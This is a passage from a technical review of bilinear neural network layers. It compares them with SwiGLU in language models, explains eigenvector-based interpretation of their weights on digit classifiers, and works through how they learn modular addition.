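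The case for bilinear layers would be considerably stronger if gated layers worked well mainly because of the product rather than the activation function, but researchers haven't settled this. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

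Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, attributes the advantage of gated layers to their multiplication. In the paper's comparison, a network that approximates a mathematical function has an error proportional to P⁻³ with gated layers and P⁻² with standard layers, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore divides the error by eight instead of four. The exponents match a familiar result in numerical analysis, where the error in approximating a smooth curve falls with the square of the number of pieces if the pieces are straight and with the cube if they are parabolic.

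Queiruga's scaling result supports the bilinear layer less than it first appears to. A ReGLU layer can join different parabolas together because its activation function switches units on and off, but each output of a single bilinear layer is one quadratic function over the whole input. Once the layer has enough hidden units to represent every such function, adding more doesn't reduce the error. A bilinear network needs more layers to go beyond quadratics, and the toy model has only one. The result also concerns reconstructing functions, and text prediction may not follow the same law.

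The formulas are similar, but that doesn't guarantee that trained layers behave alike. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* found that low-rank bilinear layers recovered little of the nonlinear part of trained Llama blocks, which use SwiGLU. The resemblance is most reliable for properties that follow from the product itself, such as the signs and growth rates above, and least reliable for those that depend on a gate being closed.

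### Shazeer's comparison

If language models became much worse without the activation function, researchers would have reason to suspect that bilinear models learn different and cruder computations. Shazeer made the first systematic comparison while trying to improve transformers rather than interpret them. He trained T5, a transformer with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, to fill in missing segments of web text. Because gated layers have three matrices instead of two, he reduced their hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same.

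The main measure is log-perplexity on unseen text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so lower is better. Shazeer then trained each model further on language-understanding tasks, including SuperGLUE (a collection of reasoning and reading tests) and SQuAD (question answering about a passage). Higher scores are better on both.

| Feed-forward layer | Log-perplexity, short training | Log-perplexity, full training | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
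|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| GLU with sigmoid | 1.982 | 1.663 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU (GELU as the gate) | 1.942 | 1.633 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

After full training, SwiGLU improves on ReLU by 0.041 and the bilinear layer by 0.029, so the product alone provides about 70% of SwiGLU's gain. The bilinear layer also beats the original GLU, which passes one side through a sigmoid. Shazeer trained four models of each kind for the short runs of 65,536 steps. In those runs, the bilinear layer led ReLU by 0.037 and the standard deviation between runs was 0.010 or less, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

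The ranking is less clear on the later tasks. The bilinear model has the highest exact-match score on SQuAD, but on GLUE, a collection of language tests, it scores 83.79 and the ReLU model scores 83.80. Shazeer calls these results noisy, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same model.

Sharkey gives the size of these models as about 120 million parameters and said in 2023 that he knew of no test at larger scale. His figure seems too low, because the dimensions in Shazeer's paper imply nearly 200 million parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers, not counting the embedding. Either way, the models are small by current standards.

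### Later comparisons

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers in decoder-style language models. Each model had six layers and about 30 million parameters, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the final loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss.

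When the models instead had equal training time, the losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336. The bilinear model made up the difference because its steps were faster. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data is abundant, but note that more efficient code could change this, because computing the Swish function together with the neighbouring multiplication would remove much of the time it adds. They report that the results held at all the sizes they tried, though they give figures for only one. They also trained bilinear models of 162 and 335 million parameters for their interpretability experiments, but report no SwiGLU models for comparison.

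In the largest direct comparison, Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each model paired a bilinear or SwiGLU feed-forward layer with softmax or bilinear attention, and he compared how much training they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference, but bilinear attention increased the training needed. The model with bilinear feed-forward layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data than the one with SwiGLU and softmax.

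Allowing for the experiment's weaknesses, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. This range is a personal judgement, not a statistical interval. The experiment used only one model for each combination, so it can't show how much of a 4% difference is due to chance.

The attention result has several other weaknesses. Bilinear attention doubles the number of matrices that compute attention scores, which makes the whole model about 10% larger. To check whether the extra matrices explained its performance, Riggs tried differential attention, a published design that is supposed to need over a third fewer training tokens than ordinary attention. It did far worse than ordinary attention in his setup. He suggests that scale, poor settings or a programming error could be responsible, and any of these could also affect the other comparisons.

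Softmax attention also ran much faster because it had specially optimised code, which Riggs set aside by treating all steps as equally fast. Bilinear attention could be faster for long texts, because one method of computing it takes time proportional to the length of the text instead of its square, although this method becomes slow when the heads are wide. The models normalised some of the vectors inside attention, so even the "full" bilinear version wasn't entirely polynomial.

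At the size of GPT-2 small (roughly 120 million parameters), the versions with bilinear components did much worse. Riggs doubts this means that they improve faster with scale. His training code came from a project that had tuned its settings for softmax attention at exactly that size, which gave the standard model an advantage. The larger runs may have been fairer only because the settings suited none of the models especially well. Separating the effects of scale and tuning would require searching for good settings for each design at several sizes.

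No published comparison appears to test bilinear feed-forward layers against SwiGLU at billions of parameters, and a related experiment suggests that results from smaller models may not hold at that scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which squares positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with scale and reached 1% of the training loss. The paper estimates that a gap of this size could be worth 20–25% of the training effort, or 15–20% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower steps.

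In Pearce and colleagues' small models, a gap of 1.2% between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU corresponded to only 6% more passes through the data. Loss falls more slowly late in a large training run, so closing a similar percentage gap there can take much more extra training. Squared ReLU's growing gap shows that a near tie at small scale may not hold at the scale of current language models. It doesn't show that the bilinear layer would fall behind too, since squared ReLU isn't a bilinear layer.

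Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on natural language tasks. They cite Pearce and colleagues, Riggs, Sharkey and others, but Sharkey's note is theoretical and contains no training runs. The claim is reasonable for models of up to about 500 million parameters in which only the feed-forward layers are bilinear. For models that also replace softmax attention, the evidence is largely a single set of runs by Riggs. All of these comparisons use complete transformers with many layers, so they don't show that one bilinear layer between an embedding and an unembedding can function as a language model.

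### Bilinear models as test beds

Bilinear models may be worth studying even if companies never build a large language model from them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make a version of this argument for their method of comparing networks. They wanted a measure that depends only on the weights, is unaffected by weight changes that leave the network's function the same, and is practical to compute for large models. They think no measure can do all of this for standard networks, so they accept the need for a different architecture. Researchers can then check approximate methods against the exact answers a bilinear model provides.

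Researchers have derived exact equations for how deep networks of purely linear layers learn, and Sharkey also suggested that bilinear layers might allow a comparable analysis of networks that compute nonlinear functions. Theorists outside interpretability use bilinear layers too. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) examines how a transformer can learn a nonlinear relationship from examples in its prompt. It uses bilinear feed-forward layers because they are the simplest gated layers, and combines them with attention that has no softmax.

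Failures on such a model may be more informative than successes. A method that can't recover a known computation when the whole network is a polynomial with available coefficients is unlikely to do better when the network contains a Swish function. If the method succeeds, its success may depend on the algebra that SwiGLU lacks, so researchers still have to test it on a standard model. The test-bed argument requires bilinear models to learn computations interesting enough to be hard to find, but not to match the performance of standard models.

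Riggs also argues that bilinear models could be useful products, though he doubts that a leading company would use one as its main model if it needed, say, 50% more resources. He distinguishes tasks where failure does little harm, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, from tasks such as driving a car, where reliability matters more than general ability. For the second kind, developers could train a small bilinear model for one task, or train it to imitate a larger model. If such systems were profitable, he thinks they might draw investment away from less reliable general-purpose AI.

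This depends on whether researchers can fully work out how a bilinear network operates. Riggs leans towards thinking they can, but calls this debatable. He also expects that training a model to be easier to interpret would reduce its performance somewhat further, which the comparisons above don't include. He considers interpreting these models a higher priority than measuring how they scale, partly because he estimates that only four or five people work on them full time.

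## Reading learned features from the weights

The toy model's interaction matrices contain everything it computes, but they are too large to read entry by entry. A classifier for images of 28 × 28 pixels has 307,720 different pixel pairs for each possible answer, counting each pixel paired with itself. Pearce and colleagues describe three procedures for reducing these weights to a form a person can examine. The right one depends on how much the analyst already knows about the layer's inputs and outputs.

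| What the analyst has | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input features and output features | Rewrite the tensor in terms of the features | A weight for every pair of input features in every output feature |
| Output directions only | Take the eigenvectors of each direction's interaction matrix | A ranked list of input patterns for each output direction |
| Neither | Higher-order singular value decomposition | A ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

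### The three procedures

Suppose an analyst has input and output features for the layer, for example from sparse autoencoders. Let Q be the symmetric interaction matrix of one output feature, and let p and q be two input features. Then pᵀQq is the weight of that pair in the output. Repeating the calculation for every pair and every output feature gives a three-way array indexed by features instead of arbitrary coordinates.

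For example, the matrix for x₁x₂ has ½ in both off-diagonal entries. With p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), the weights are 0 for p with itself, 0.4 for p with q and 0.48 for q with itself. If the input contains p with strength a and q with strength b, the output is 0.8ab + 0.48b². The coefficient of ab is 0.8 because the 0.4 counts once for each order of the pair.

The new array can be very large, but most of it is irrelevant to any one input. If 30 features out of a dictionary of 2,048 are active, only 465 of about 2.1 million pairs can contribute. However, the dictionaries come from activations on a dataset, so the analysis no longer depends only on the weights.

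The second procedure needs only an output direction u. The analyst combines the outputs' interaction matrices, weighted by the entries of u, into one symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors vᵢ of Q, each of length 1, and their eigenvalues λᵢ then give the output along u as

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term depends on only one eigenvector, so there are no cross terms. The direction u can be a single answer or the difference between two answers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition* that the difference between two symmetric matrices is also symmetric and has its own eigenvectors.

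Keeping only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the approximation to Q with the smallest squared error in the matrix entries for a given rank. This error doesn't depend on the images the model will see, so an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue may contribute little if real images hardly overlap with it. In some of its illustrations, *Weight-based Decomposition* therefore ranks eigenvectors by their average contribution on real images. The first eigenvector in this ranking often has the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

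Higher-order singular value decomposition needs no features. The analyst writes each output's interaction matrix as a long row and stacks the rows. For a classifier with ten answers and a layer that receives 512 numbers, this gives ten rows of 262,144 entries. An ordinary singular value decomposition splits this stack into at most ten terms. Each term has an output direction, a long row and a singular value that measures the term's size. The analyst can fold the row back into a square interaction matrix and take its eigenvectors as before.

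### How to read an eigenvector

An eigenvector of the bilinear layer is a vector in the embedding space. Multiplying it by the transpose of the embedding matrix gives one number per pixel, which Pearce and colleagues draw as an image with positive regions in blue and negative ones in red. An input's overlap with the eigenvector is the sum of each pixel's brightness times that pixel's number. The model squares this overlap and multiplies the result by the eigenvalue.

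Squaring makes the eigenvector's sign arbitrary, so swapping blue and red doesn't change its contribution. If an image bright only in the blue region has an overlap of 3 and one bright only in the red region has an overlap of −3, both squared overlaps are 9. If an image is bright in both regions, the overlap is 3 − 3 = 0 and the eigenvector contributes nothing. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The eigenvalue's sign does matter, because an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can only raise a score and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.

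Looking at a single eigenvector can be misleading. In a model from *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activate the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The model doesn't necessarily mistake 4s for 1s, because the first negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks. According to the paper, the two contributions should cancel.

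Negative contributions can also decide the model's answer. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that also resembled a 6 and an 8. The positive eigenvectors raised the scores for all three digits about equally, but the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8, so the model classified the image as a 5. The model also misclassified a 2 as a 7 because its flat top stroke and steep diagonal matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than they matched the more curved patterns for 2.

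### Handwritten digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues ran their main image experiments on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their standard network embeds the 784 pixels in 512 dimensions, computes 512 products and converts these directly into ten scores. Each answer therefore has 512 eigenvectors. Their diagram shows no separate output map D, but this doesn't change what the network can compute.

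Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14 and the most negative is −0.18. The first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but mostly detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where the horizontal stroke should be. For the digit 4, the first negative eigenvector marks a region that, if filled in, would usually turn the 4 into a 9.

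Some eigenvectors for digits resemble a whole digit, while those for clothing mostly pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The squared overlap works well for detecting edges because a blue strip beside a red strip gives a large result when one side is bright and the other dark, whichever side is bright, and a small result when both are equally bright.

Pearce and colleagues tested whether these patterns are accidents of training by training five models at each of six widths from 30 to 1,000 and comparing eigenvectors of the same rank. The top eigenvectors of different runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, which was generally higher for wider models. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, but this baseline is too low for digit images, which are smooth and concentrated in the centre.

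*Weight-based Decomposition* had earlier made a more lenient comparison. It took each eigenvector of a model of width 300 and searched other models for the best match. For the first five or so eigenvectors per digit, the best matches in models of the same width had a similarity of about 0.9. In models of width 30, the top matches were between 0.5 and 0.6. The paper notes that patterns with only moderate similarity can still look alike.

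Both papers also deleted the smaller eigenvalues and measured how well the reduced model classified images. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit, positive and negative together, cost less than 1% in accuracy. That is 100 eigenvectors out of 3,000. Pearce and colleagues found similar curves for all six widths and put the loss from keeping only a handful at 0.01%. (This figure may be a slip for 0.01, or 1%, because the scale of the accompanying chart stops at 0.1%.)

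The deletion experiment is stronger evidence than the pictures because it shows that the top eigenvectors are enough to do the task, but only on images like those in the test set. The deleted terms could still matter for unusual inputs, where an exact account of the weights would be most valuable.

### Using eigenvectors to find overfitting

A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training images that don't help with new ones. In the digit models, overfitting is visible in the eigenvectors. Models trained without any countermeasure put large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where handwriting rarely reaches.

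Adding random noise to every pixel during training removed most of these weights, probably because a weight on a rarely used pixel helps with only a few training images but disturbs the score of every image once the pixels are noisy. Pearce and colleagues trained models with five noise levels, measured by the length of the noise vector. An average digit has a length of about 0.3 on this scale, and noise of length 1 leaves it heavily distorted but still recognisable. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, then 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2% as the noise increased. Moderate noise slightly improved accuracy and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The highest level made them look even more like digits, but accuracy fell below that of the model without noise.

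Other common techniques helped less. Turning random pixels fully black or white reduced both accuracy and readability. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no visible effect. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smoothed the accidental weights without removing them and split some patterns into several eigenvectors with the same shape in different places.

The paper's main text says that noise lowers the number of important eigenvectors, but an appendix that measures the effect finds an increase. The appendix calculates the number by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values and dividing by the sum of their squares. Two equal eigenvalues give 2, while eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 give about 1.2, so small ones hardly count. By this measure, noise produces more important eigenvectors, each more specialised, while weight decay (a penalty on large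 weights) reduces their number. The measurement is more reliable than the main text's claim. It also means that the standard models have few important eigenvectors partly because they were trained with strong weight decay.

### A classifier with a hidden target

Nobody has a list of the features a network should learn from ordinary digits, so Pearce and colleagues turned to a task with a known answer, a challenge Stephen Casper set in 2023. Casper had trained a network on a hidden rule and asked others to discover the rule from the network. The rule uses an image's cosine similarity to one particular 1 and to that 1's complement (its photographic negative). Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods that required the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

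Casper's network isn't bilinear, so the eigenvector method doesn't work on it. Pearce and colleagues instead trained a bilinear model on the same task. They used the difference between the scores for "true" and "false" as their output direction, because the softmax probabilities of two answers depend only on that difference.

One eigenvector dominated, with an eigenvalue of 0.19. The next largest eigenvalues were 0.02 on the positive side and −0.04 and −0.02 on the negative side. The dominant eigenvector was enough for the task when the bias served as its cut-off. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues sharpened the boundary between "true" and "false" to fit the training images, and they disappeared when the researchers used stronger measures against overfitting. One of them seemed to penalise diagonal strokes.

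A version with four pixels shows why one eigenvector can detect both the target and its complement. Suppose the target is (1, 1, 0, 0), its complement is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1). The overlaps of the two patterns with (1, 1, −1, −1) are 2 and −2, which both square to 4. An image with half of each pattern, (1, 0, 1, 0), has an overlap of zero, as does an all-white image.

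The experiment shows that the method can recover a hidden rule from the weights of a bilinear model. It doesn't show how Casper's network implemented the rule, since a different architecture could produce the same labels in a different way. Pearce and colleagues stress that their method requires neither the dataset nor a hint, which is true of the analysis, but training the bilinear replacement required images and labels. The task also suits the method unusually well, because it needs only one squared overlap and a cut-off.

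### Adversarial masks

If the eigenvectors describe what the network uses, they should also show how to fool it. Pearce and colleagues used them to make masks, fixed patterns that can be added to any image to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. They built the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the model.

Adding the eigenvector's own pattern to the image is too imprecise, because patterns for different digits overlap. If the target pattern is (1, 0) and another digit's pattern is (0.6, 0.8), adding (1, 0) raises the image's overlap with the target by 1 and with the other pattern by 0.6. Adding the mask (1, −0.75) instead raises the overlap with the target by 1 and leaves the overlap with the other pattern unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The researchers applied the same idea to ten top positive eigenvectors at once. They used the pseudoinverse, a generalisation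 of the matrix inverse, to find a mask that changes the image's overlap with one eigenvector but not with the other nine.

A mask made from an eigenvector for the digit 3 no longer looks like a 3. Pearce and colleagues tested masks from three top eigenvectors on a model trained with noise. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the model gave the chosen wrong digit more often. For a model trained without noise, the researchers placed the mask only on pixels near the edge that fewer than 1% of images use. This also worked, confirming that the weights they had identified as overfitting affect the model's answers.

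Such a mask is less reliable because the overlap is squared. If an image has an overlap of 2 with the eigenvector and the mask adds 3, the square rises from 4 to 25. If the image's overlap is −2, the same mask reduces the square from 4 to 1 and makes the chosen wrong answer less likely. Shuffled pixels are an easy baseline to beat, since a shuffled mask loses all its spatial structure. A comparison with a mask made from average images of each digit would show more clearly what the eigenvectors add.

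Researchers have begun to use causal tests of this kind outside image classification. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, 2024) studies a maze-solving agent with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. The paper proposes a way to test whether probes, which are directions fitted to predict a concept from a network's activations, correspond to something that affects behaviour. Its example is the agent's ability to track a piece of cheese.

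### Readable patterns and mechanisms

The full set of eigenvectors reproduces every score for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves an unexplained error. This exactness is the best argument for treating the eigenvectors as the network's mechanism, but it doesn't distinguish them from other exact decompositions, such as the original hidden units.

Orthogonality is one way the method can impose structure that the network lacks. Suppose two hidden units compute the squared overlaps with p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), and the output is their sum. These patterns aren't perpendicular, so they can't both be eigenvectors. The eigenvectors lie along p + q = (1.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 1.6, and p − q = (0.4, −0.8), with eigenvalue 0.4. An analyst reading the eigenvectors would therefore see neither of the original patterns.

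Something similar may happen with real digits. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 shows a 1 at one slant in its positive region and a 1 at a different slant in its negative region. The paper treats this as an eigenvector with two meanings, which is possible because the overlap is squared. It could also be the contrast between two overlapping patterns, as in the example above. We can't tell which explanation is right from the picture alone.

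Mixed meanings could become more common with sparser inputs. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes a hypothetical dataset in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the image. It predicts that a single eigenvector would contain four unrelated patterns, one in each quarter. Because no image would contain two of these patterns, they would not interfere with each other, and training would not favor separating them. Language is similarly sparse, because any passage contains only a few of the thousands of possible words.

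The eigenvectors can also change when the network's function doesn't. The basis between the embedding and the bilinear layer is arbitrary, and eigenvectors depend on it. For the function x₁x₂ with an embedding that leaves both inputs alone, the two patterns are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Suppose the embedding doubles x₁ and the next layer halves it again. The function is the same, but the decomposition is now

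x₁x₂ = ⅛(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅛(2x₁ − x₂)²

and the patterns have become 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. Taking eigenvectors of the matrix for raw pixels, instead of the matrix for the embedded image, would remove this dependence. The similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs suggests that training usually settles on comparable embeddings, so the problem may be modest in practice.

Decomposing each digit separately introduces another arbitrary choice. Adding the same matrix to all ten interaction matrices changes every score by the same amount. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but every eigenvector can change. In the hidden-target test, Pearce and colleagues avoided this by using the difference between the two scores. For ten digits, an analyst could first subtract the average of the ten matrices. In a small language model, *Weight-based Decomposition* similarly subtracts an average over other verbs to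 isolate what is specific to "swim".

The causal tests don't resolve these ambiguities. In the example with p and q, keeping both eigenvectors gives the same model as keeping p and q. Any other set of patterns that adds up to the same matrix would pass the deletion test as well as the top ten eigenvectors do. The tests show that the top eigenvectors together capture what matters for the task, but they don't show that each one is a separate part of the mechanism.

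The ambiguity nearly disappears when one eigenvalue dominates. If an interaction matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, it computes a multiple of a single squared overlap, and the pattern in that overlap is fixed up to scale and sign. The hidden-target model is close to this case, since its main eigenvalue is almost five times the size of the next. The evidence for reading its main eigenvector as the mechanism is therefore much stronger than the evidence for reading each of the digit 5's eigenvectors separately, because the digit 5's eigenvalues are closer in size and include 0.14, 0.11, −0.18 and −0.16.

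Judging the pictures by eye adds uncertainty. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and *Weight-based Decomposition* chooses it so that the blue region resembles the images that most activate the eigenvector, which makes the picture look more like a digit. Many methods may also produce attractive pictures when applied to digits. Researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, used dictionary learning on small ReLU networks trained on MNIST. They found that the features "often appeared interpretable" and matched individual digits, but also suggested that small models may have no crisp abstractions to find. A picture that looks like part of a 5 is weak evidence of a learned feature if a very different method gives similar pictures on a different kind of network.

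### Patterns shared between answers

Several digits share strokes, and a network might compute a stroke once and use it for all of them. Decomposing each digit separately can't show this directly, because eigenvectors for different digits can overlap, even though those for one digit are perpendicular to each other. A stroke that belongs to both 5 and 7 may therefore appear in both decompositions in slightly different forms.

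*Weight-based Decomposition* gives two formulas for combining the outputs but reports no experiment with either. The first rebuilds the whole bilinear tensor from the eigenvectors of all the outputs, using the pseudoinverse to avoid counting similar output directions twice. The sum is exact, but near-duplicate eigenvectors remain separate terms. The second is the higher-order singular value decomposition, which finds output directions that account for as much of the tensor as possible.

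Pearce and colleagues later applied the second formula to their MNIST model. The most important output direction, with a singular value of 0.63, separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The next, at 0.56, divides digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Some directions mostly reflect a single digit, such as 5 or 6, and the less important ones are harder to describe. The researchers concluded that the results were no easier to interpret than separate decompositions for each digit, but expect the method to be more useful for models with many possible answers. The method also adds a second orthogonality constraint, because it requires the output directions to be perpendicular to one another. Pearce and colleagues suggest that applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor might relax such constraints.

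### Two bilinear layers

The eigenvector method can be applied to a deeper network one layer at a time, starting from the output. *Weight-based Decomposition* did this for an MNIST model with two bilinear layers, first decomposing the second layer for one digit's score. Each resulting eigenvector is a direction in the first layer's output, so it can serve as the output direction u for decomposing the first layer. This produces a tree with the score at the root and pixel patterns at the leaves. At a width of 300, a complete tree has 90,000 patterns per digit, and each additional layer multiplies that number by 300.

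In practice, the second layer usually had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative eigenvalue for each digit. For the digit 6, the first-layer patterns fell into four groups:

| Second-layer eigenvalue | First-layer patterns with positive eigenvalues | First-layer patterns with negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Sharp lines specific to a 6 | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
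| Negative | Sharp lines unlike a 6 | Vague shapes like a 6 |

The paper's hypothesis is that this arrangement helps the model reject images that only resemble a 6. Such an image matches the vague 6-like shapes, which lowers the score, but doesn't match the sharp lines well enough to make up for this. A real 6 matches the sharp lines strongly enough to overcome the penalty.

The hypothesis leaves out an effect of the second squaring. In the branch with the positive second-layer eigenvalue, a strong match with the vague non-6 shapes makes the first-layer sum very negative. The second layer squares this sum, so the match raises the score for 6 instead of lowering it. The model must offset this somewhere, perhaps through the sharp non-6 lines in the other branch. The pictures don't show how large the two effects are, so checking this would require measuring both branches on images of other digits.

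## Modular addition: an algorithm the small model can learn exactly

Unlike digit recognition, addition modulo a prime p has a known solution, which researchers can compare with what a network has learned. The inputs are two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 5, for example, 2 and 4 give 1. A bilinear layer can solve the task with a little trigonometry, and researchers have found much the same algorithm in trained standard networks.

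### The construction

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced equally around a circle, with a at angle ωa and ω = 2π/p, then adding b means turning by a further ωb. A sum of p or more reaches or passes the starting point and lands at the angle of its remainder modulo p. The construction also works with ω = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is any whole number from 1 to p − 1. Adding 1 then moves k places around the circle instead of one.

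The input is a one-hot vector for a followed by one for b, with 2p entries in total. A row of L can store cos ωk for k = 0, …, p − 1 in its first half and zeros in its second half, so its dot product with the input is cos ωa. Other rows can give sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb in the same way. Four hidden units multiply these values in pairs. The last column shows the results for p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, where ω is 72 degrees.

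| Hidden unit | Value from L | Value from R | Product in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos ωa | cos ωb | −0.25 |
| 2 | sin ωa | sin ωb | −0.56 |
| 3 | sin ωa | cos ωb | 0.18 |
| 4 | cos ωa | sin ωb | 0.77 |

By the angle-addition formulas, unit 1 minus unit 2 is cos ω(a+b), and unit 3 plus unit 4 is sin ω(a+b). The matrix D computes these two combinations. For each possible answer c, the unembedding multiplies them by cos ωc and sin ωc and adds the results:

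logit_c = cos ω(a+b) cos ωc + sin ω(a+b) sin ωc = cos ω(a+b−c)

This score is largest when c is the right answer. In the example, the two combinations are 0.31 and 0.95, the cosine and sine of 72 degrees, which is the angle of the number 1. The score is therefore 1 for c = 1, about 0.31 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and about −0.81 for 3 and 4.

Constructing these weights proves that the toy model can solve the task, but not that training will find this solution.

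Four units per frequency is a natural number, but three are enough. The product (cos ωa + sin ωa)(cos ωb + sin ωb), minus units 1 and 2, also equals sin ω(a+b). *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) shows where the four come from. The whole addition table, written as a three-way array, splits into separate blocks for the different frequencies, and each block is a sum of four mutually orthogonal terms, which match the four hidden units.

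No single unit computes the sum. Unit 1 equals ½cos ω(a+b) + ½cos ω(a−b), so half of its variation depends on a − b, and this part disappears only when D subtracts unit 2. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines the Fourier fraction as the share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on a + b. It is exactly one half for all four units, even though the model's answers are perfect.

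The eigenvector method from the previous section doesn't recover the four units either. One frequency gives each answer's interaction matrix two equal positive eigenvalues and two equal negative ones, and any rotation of the eigenvectors within the plane shared by an equal pair is equally valid. An analyst could read the frequency from the eigenvectors, but not how the computation is divided among the hidden units.

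### Why one frequency is fragile

With p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the two best wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the margin is about 0.0015. Changing the frequency k doesn't widen the margin, because 113 is prime and a new k only changes which wrong answers come closest. To assign 99% probability to the right answer, the model would have to multiply its logits by about 3,400, which requires large weights that weight decay penalises. With such a small margin, a small error in the weights could also change the answer.

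Adding several frequencies solves the problem because their near misses are at different places. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate this with frequencies from a transformer they trained for p = 113. An answer 8 places from the right one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer 16 places away scores above 0.96 at both, but −0.65 at frequency 52. (The paper prints −0.56.)

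Their transformer used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on all five, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59, so the margin rises to 2.41. The bilinear construction needs 20 hidden units for these five frequencies. With all 56 distinct frequencies, it needs 224 units, and the right answer scores 56 while every wrong answer scores −0.5.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For p = 113, their formula guarantees that four randomly chosen frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. They note that networks can also learn single-frequency solutions, but rarely and only under extreme training settings.

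### A bilinear network trained on the task

In 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer and a linear unembedding on addition modulo 113. Its input was two one-hot vectors joined into a single vector of length 226. Its hidden layer had 64 units, enough for 16 frequencies at four units each. They split all 12,769 pairs of numbers into 60% for training and 40% for validation, and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 512 pairs.

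The network could have fit the training set without learning any trigonometry. The product of the one-hot entries for a and b is 1 only for that pair of inputs, so a bilinear layer with enough hidden units can memorize any table of answers. Only performance on the held-out validation pairs distinguishes memorization from a general method.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed at chance, about 1% with 113 possible answers. Much later, validation accuracy jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking" and first reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on similar tasks.

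The network kept changing after the jump. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues plotted the frequencies in its input weights and compared saved copies of the model using tensor similarity. The frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest level. The network therefore reached perfect validation accuracy before its mechanism was complete. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so the network could still improve its margins by replacing or strengthening frequencies.

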